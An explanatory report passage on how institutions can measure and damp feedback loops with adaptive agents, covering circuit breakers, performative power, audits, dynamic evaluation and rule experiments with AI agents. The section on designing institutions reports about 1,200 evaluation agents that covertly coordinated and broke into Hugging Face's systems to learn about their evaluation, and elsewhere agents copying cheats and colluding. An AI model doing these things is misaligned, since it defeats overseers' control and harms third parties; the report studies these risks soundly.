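- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US shares and futures, released preliminary findings after 12 days. Their full report took almost five months, as SEC (2010) records.
- Within the year, exchanges began a trial of "circuit breakers" that paused trading in a single share after a sharp move. A mistaken trade could set them off.
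- In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, called *limit up-limit down*.
- The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019, according to the LULD Plan's website. That was almost nine years after the crash.

The new rule prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent price. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* gives the width as 5% for the most liquid securities and 10% for most others. Trading stops for five minutes if no trade within the band is possible for more than 15 seconds. Regulators needed years to settle a rule that works in seconds, so a slow institution can restrain fast agents if it sets up an automatic response in advance.

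The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can do harm faster than an institution can rewrite its rules. It is much weaker evidence about co-adaptation, because the programs only had to react to one another's trades to cause the fall, not learn new tactics. It is also much weaker evidence about monoculture, because about 250 firms traded E-mini contracts during the hour that regulators examined. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes flash crashes in markets with language-model traders as a plausible risk, not something that has already happened.

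Share prices are also easier to protect than most proxies. An exchange can see a crash within seconds and pause trading for five minutes with little disruption. An insurer may need months to notice that a diagnosis code has become unreliable, and it can't stop paying hospitals while it investigates. It could set a band around each hospital's coding rate and review patients' records whenever the rate left the band. But a band that moved with recent figures would catch sudden jumps and could miss a steady rise, such as the average rise at the hospitals where complex coding grew fastest.

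## How loops can be measured and damped

A band around a hospital's coding rate can catch a sudden jump but can't show what caused it. To damp a loop reliably, an institution has to know how much of a change comes from its own system and whether its response makes the change larger or smaller.

### How far an algorithm can move people

Hardt and colleagues write a firm's performative power, the largest average change it could cause in people's data, as:

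*P* = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s data now, and *z*(*u*, *f*) is what those data would be if the firm deployed algorithm *f*. The function "dist" measures the distance between the two, and E averages over chance. An investigator chooses the people and the data to suit the question. They could measure YouTube's power over creators by the length of their videos, and its power over viewers by the hours they spend on one genre. Nobody can try every algorithm, but the effect of any single one gives a lower bound on *P*.

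In Hardt and colleagues' market model, a monopoly has the most performative power. Two firms with interchangeable services can have none, because people who dislike one firm's demands can switch to the other.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power in online search. Its example was the case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Over five months, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

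| Change on Google | Share of its clicks the result lost |
|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% (click rate falls from 43% to 24%) |
| First result moves down two places | More than 50% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Shopping box appears, first result stays first | 23% |
| Shopping box and advertisements appear, first result moves down one place | 66% |

The last two rows cover only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The participants were people the researchers knew or could reach by email, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. But the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom.

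The first result got the most clicks on average in every order the researchers tried. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings were close to performatively stable. Clicks alone would therefore support several different orders. Relevance still mattered, because Google's own top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

The experiment measures one part of the loop, the effect of the ranking on users. It shows how much a website gains by moving up the ranking, but 85 people are too few to make any website rewrite its pages. To estimate the loop gain, researchers would also need to know how websites respond to that incentive and how Google then changes its ranking.

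### Separating the model's influence from other changes

An institution that never varies its model can't measure that model's influence. In the coin example, retraining settles at a weight of 0.143, where the feature's real effect is also 0.143. The data would look the same if the feature's natural effect were 0.143 and there were no feedback. If the institution also has records from when the weight was zero and the effect was 0.1, it can calculate the feedback strength by dividing the rise in the effect (0.043) by the rise in the weight (0.143), which gives 0.3.

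Varying predictions at random within one period is safer than comparing two periods, because something else might have changed between them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work that treats each past prediction as one more input when modelling outcomes. This requires the institution to have recorded its predictions, and it works if they contained suitable random variation. It can fail if each prediction was a smooth, exact function of the person's features, because the analyst then can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features.

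Ordinary drift detectors show that incoming data has changed, which engineers call *drift*, but they don't show whether the model caused the change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. It temporarily replaces the model's decisions with a fixed pattern that switches at regular intervals. For example, a bank could approve everyone in one savings bracket and refuse everyone in another, then swap the brackets after every 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, each bracket should grow while the bank is approving it. Growth from another cause is unlikely to match the timing of the swaps.

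In simulations of 100,000 cases, the test nearly always found strong feedback but often missed weak feedback. When there was no feedback, it wrongly detected some in up to 20% of runs, although Gower-Winter and colleagues had set the significance level at 1%. It also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. They had to add the feedback to their datasets themselves, because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback.

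The test is expensive because the bank has to make some decisions it knows to be wrong. In medicine, doing this would usually be unethical. The test also has to run early, because once a model is performatively stable, the data stop changing, leaving no drift to detect even if the model's influence is large.

### When the untreated group adapts too

Companies often measure a new system with a *holdout*, a random group that keeps the old one. The comparison gives the full effect only if what one person receives doesn't affect how others behave. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think this assumption is reasonable for search clicks over a short period, because users don't see one another's clicks. It is much less reasonable when the same producers serve both groups, as creators do in experiments on social media feeds.

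Suppose 90% of employers on a job site start using an AI screener that favours tailored letters, while a random 10% holdout continue to read applications themselves. Applicants can't tell which employers use the screener, so they tailor all their letters more, and the average tailoring score rises from 5 to 8 in both groups. Comparing the groups would show no effect on the letters, even though the screener raised the average score by 3 points.

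One solution is to hold out whole markets that share few producers, such as separate countries or unrelated kinds of job, but this leaves far fewer units to compare. A site with a million users may have only 40 kinds of job, so a chance difference between a few of them can hide a real effect.

In a *staggered rollout*, a company introduces the system to all markets in stages, in random order. It can then compare the markets that have the system with those still waiting, and the change over time helps to show whether the institution's response is reinforcing or damping. In the linear loop, the proxy keeps rising after its first jump if the response is reinforcing, and drops back if it is damping. A company that waits only a week between stages could miss this later movement, and applicants in the waiting markets may start to adapt before the system arrives.

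### A four-way test for joint amplification

To find out whether two sides amplify each other, researchers need to vary both. They could randomly give some markets access to AI tools and separately let the institution change its rules in only some markets, which produces four groups.

The table applies the linear loop to such a test, with *r* = 0.8. The tools raise the proxy by 1 before anyone reacts, and an institution that is free to change its rules raises the reward by 0.5 for its own reasons. The columns differ in how the institution then reacts to the proxy.

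| AI tools | Rules | No reaction (*s* = 0) | Reinforcing (*s* = 0.75) | Damping (*s* = −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Free to change | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Free to change | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.875 |
| Joint effect minus the two separate effects | | 0 | 1.5 | −0.375 |

The last row is positive when the institution reinforces the proxy and negative when it damps it.

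A positive result could also occur because AI tools make producers respond more strongly to any reward, which raises *r*. The two changes together would then have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, even if the institution never looked at the proxy. A fifth group could distinguish the two causes if it had the tools but its rewards followed a schedule fixed in advance. Any extra rise in the group with free rules would then have to come from the institution's reaction.

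The test needs many markets, because estimating the last row takes about four times as many as estimating the average effect of the tools with the same precision. Some conditions are also hard to enforce. A job site can freeze its ranking formula, but it can't stop employers from losing trust in cover letters. It can withhold its own writing tool, but applicants can still use ChatGPT. The study of German petrol stations comes closest to this design, but both sides in that study were sellers.

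### Scoring what only real improvement can raise

If people can raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure, the institution can give more weight to features that are harder to fake. A lender might count steady income, which helps people repay, instead of the number of credit lines.

Past data alone can't show which features would improve people's results if they raised them. The number of credit lines a person holds, for example, may have predicted repayment accurately before anyone opened them to impress a lender, even if opening one doesn't make a person more likely to repay. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that designing a rule that rewards improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. An institution may need to run experiments, such as helping a random group of people raise one feature and checking whether their results improve.

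A gameable feature can still be useful if its weight is low enough. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have studied how scoring rules direct people's effort. In a simple example, an hour of study raises a student's exam and homework marks by one point each, while an hour of copying raises the homework mark by three points and the exam mark by none. If homework has a weight of *b* and the exam has a weight of 1 − *b*, studying earns 1 point an hour and copying earns 3*b*, so the student studies as long as *b* is below one third. If an AI tool raises the return on copying to ten points an hour, the limit falls to one tenth.

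The lower weight here changes what people spend their time on, whereas committing to underuse a signal aims to make decisions more accurate. The lower weight also discards information. Homework shows persistence that an exam may miss, so a school that gives homework a weight of one tenth learns less about students who would never have copied.

Institutions can also protect a score against gaming by raising the cutoff, but this makes it harder for honest applicants to qualify. Suppose a lender expects everyone to inflate their credit score by 50 points and raises its cutoff from 700 to 750. An applicant with an honest 720 who would have repaid must now raise their score by 30 points or go without the loan. Researchers use the term *social burden* for the effort and expense deserving people need to be accepted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, within a broad class of assumptions about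 how people behave, assuming perfectly rational gaming leads to rules with the highest social burden.

### Rewarding later outcomes

An institution can also delay part of the reward until it knows what happened. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of prediction markets, which pay based on real events rather than a measure that participants can game. In the linear loop, delaying part of the reward this way weakens the link between the proxy and the reward.

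The best evidence comes from settings where claims are easy to check, such as the simulated market with warrants and curl's reproducible bug reports. Elsewhere, the outcome used as a check must be chosen carefully. If an insurer paid for anaemia only when the patient had a transfusion, it would stop paying for many doubtful codes. But it would also give hospitals a reason to transfuse patients who don't need it, which is worse than a wrong code on a bill.

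The institution can also influence the outcome it is checking, as when a lender predicts a default and charges a high interest rate that causes it. Waiting for outcomes is hardest on people without savings or a reputation. For example, a journal could reward authors only after someone had replicated their results, but a young researcher might need the credit years earlier.

### Random audits

Some outcomes never become public, so the institution has to check them itself. It can't check them all, but it can examine a random sample thoroughly and penalise false claims.

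Let *G* be the gain from a false claim, *F* the penalty on top of repaying the gain, and *q* the chance of an audit. If audits always find the truth, a false claim stops paying when

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *F*)

In the earlier example, a doubtful anaemia code was worth $12,000 to the hospital. If the insurer only takes back the $12,000, the hospital loses nothing by trying, however many bills the insurer checks. If the insurer adds a penalty of $36,000, auditing a quarter of the bills is enough to cancel the hospital's expected gain. With a penalty of $108,000, auditing a tenth is enough.

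High penalties also hurt honest hospitals, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly reject 5% of valid codes. With a quarter of bills audited and a $36,000 penalty, an honest hospital loses an average of $600 for each valid code it submits. Some hospitals would respond by leaving out real but borderline diagnoses, and the codes would then understate how ill their patients are.

A random audit of 400 charts would also estimate the share of wrong codes to within about five percentage points, whereas an audit of a suspicious hospital reveals little about the others. An insurer that repeated the random audit each year could see whether the codes were drifting away from patients' real condition, even if the average coding rate rose too slowly to trigger an alarm.

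Late audits may not undo what agents have learned. In Vaid's experiments, most agents still copied a teammate's cheat after reading that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. An institution that audits AI agents may therefore also need to remove accepted cheats from the records that later agents read.

### Slowing the faster side

An institution can reduce the mismatch in speed by limiting how often agents may act. A marketplace could let sellers change their listings only once a month, which would give it time to measure the response to one set of changes before the next.

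Limits also make it harder to find a loophole by trial and error. Suppose a seller's rewrites vary in appeal only by chance, following a bell curve. The best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of two about 0.6. A seller limited to ten attempts therefore keeps about three-fifths of the advantage they would get from 100, so the limit has to be strict to make much difference.

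Sellers can get around it by running tests on a private copy of the shop page with the same model that buyers use. The marketplace could make this harder by keeping details of the page secret, but it can't control which models the public can run. Application caps have a similar weakness, because they limit how many applications people submit but not how many drafts they test first.

A slower market can also hurt honest sellers. A seller who finds an error in a product's safety information shouldn't have to wait a month to correct it. An exception for corrections would solve this, but it would give sellers a reason to describe every change as a correction.

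### Testing agents against counterparts that adapt

Developers usually test an AI agent on a fixed set of tasks. For a billing agent, that could mean last year's claims and last year's insurers. Suppose agent A earns $100 per claim in this test and agent B earns $90. A developer relying on the test would choose A. But if insurers respond to A's aggressive coding by rejecting more of its claims, A's income may fall to $60 per claim while B's falls only to $85, which would make B the better choice.

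Trivedi and colleagues call for *dynamic evaluation*, in which the other parties change their behaviour in response to the agent. In their account, these counterparts must adapt strategically, not just at random, and their behaviour should be calibrated against real use. The designers must decide how many steps ahead each side reasons about the other and what kind of equilibrium they are testing for. Scores must be comparable across different agents and different groups of counterparts. Trivedi and colleagues find that no existing approach meets all these requirements. Many tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, include other parties that only follow a script.

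Simulated counterparts may also adapt differently from real ones, and small changes to a simulation can alter the result, as they did in the market with lying sellers. If developers train an agent on the test, it could learn to exploit the simulated insurer and might become worse at dealing with a real one.

### Designing institutions for agents

Several proposals from 2026 call for designing new institutions for AI agents instead of adapting human ones. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) suggests placing populations with the same agents, tasks and resources under different rules and comparing the results. Any consistent difference would then come from the rules. Researchers can rarely do this with human institutions, because the people and their history differ as well.

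Scientific publishing is Törnberg's main example. Under an *evaluate-to-publish* rule, an agent's operator would earn credits by writing adequate reviews and use them to submit papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator who submits ten papers would have to supply about thirty. The supply of reviews would then grow with the number of papers, as it does under ICML's rule that authors must nominate reviewers. Törnberg warns that operators might write superficial reviews or trade favours, and that the credits could keep newcomers out. Checking the quality of reviews would help, but it would also add to the reviewing work.

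Formal rules may not cover what agents do. Törnberg cites an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. They found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation. Experiments that test rules therefore have to look for unexpected coordination as well as compliance.

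Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that uses several of these ideas and publishes its rules in machine-readable form. The proposal includes no results from it, so the evidence for designed institutions comes from other experiments.

The strongest test so far is the *Institutional AI* experiment mentioned earlier, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the agents' instructions didn't. It simulated markets in which two AI firms chose how much of several products to make and could collude by specialising in different ones. A public file listed the forbidden conduct, the penalties and how firms could regain good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, and another applied the penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without these rules and in 5.6% of 90 runs with them.

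These penalties lowered the reward for colluding, which makes them a damping response. But the rules stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested how agents adapt to an institution and not how the two adapt to each other. Both the enforcement program and the researchers judged collusion from market results, so both could have missed collusion that didn't affect those results. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, argues for using such rules much more widely but doesn't test them.

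Other experiments confirm that rules affect what AI agents do. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only the rules of a simulated market changed its prices, its efficiency and how buyers and sellers shared the gains. The experiment was small, with four families of models and five trading periods. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) compares each helpful rule change with a more capable model under the old rules, to avoid crediting the rule for something a better model would have achieved anyway. It also includes conditions in which the rule should stop helping if the proposed explanation is right.

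Many experiments are also too short for a feedback loop to build up. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes POLIS, a study that varied institutional rules and counted attempted violations separately from successful ones. The simulated world in POLIS resets after every episode, so agents can't gradually change the conditions they face.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that can change their own rules. The agents share a fishery that collapses if they overfish. After each round, they discuss new laws, write them as short programs and vote on them. Laws that pass stay in force. When fish were plentiful, this self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish for everyone to survive, although reserves or more reasoning by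 the agents helped somewhat.

Researchers could run the four-way test in a fishery like this at low cost. They would give better fishing tools to half the communities, freeze the laws in half of each group, and compare catch sizes across all four groups.
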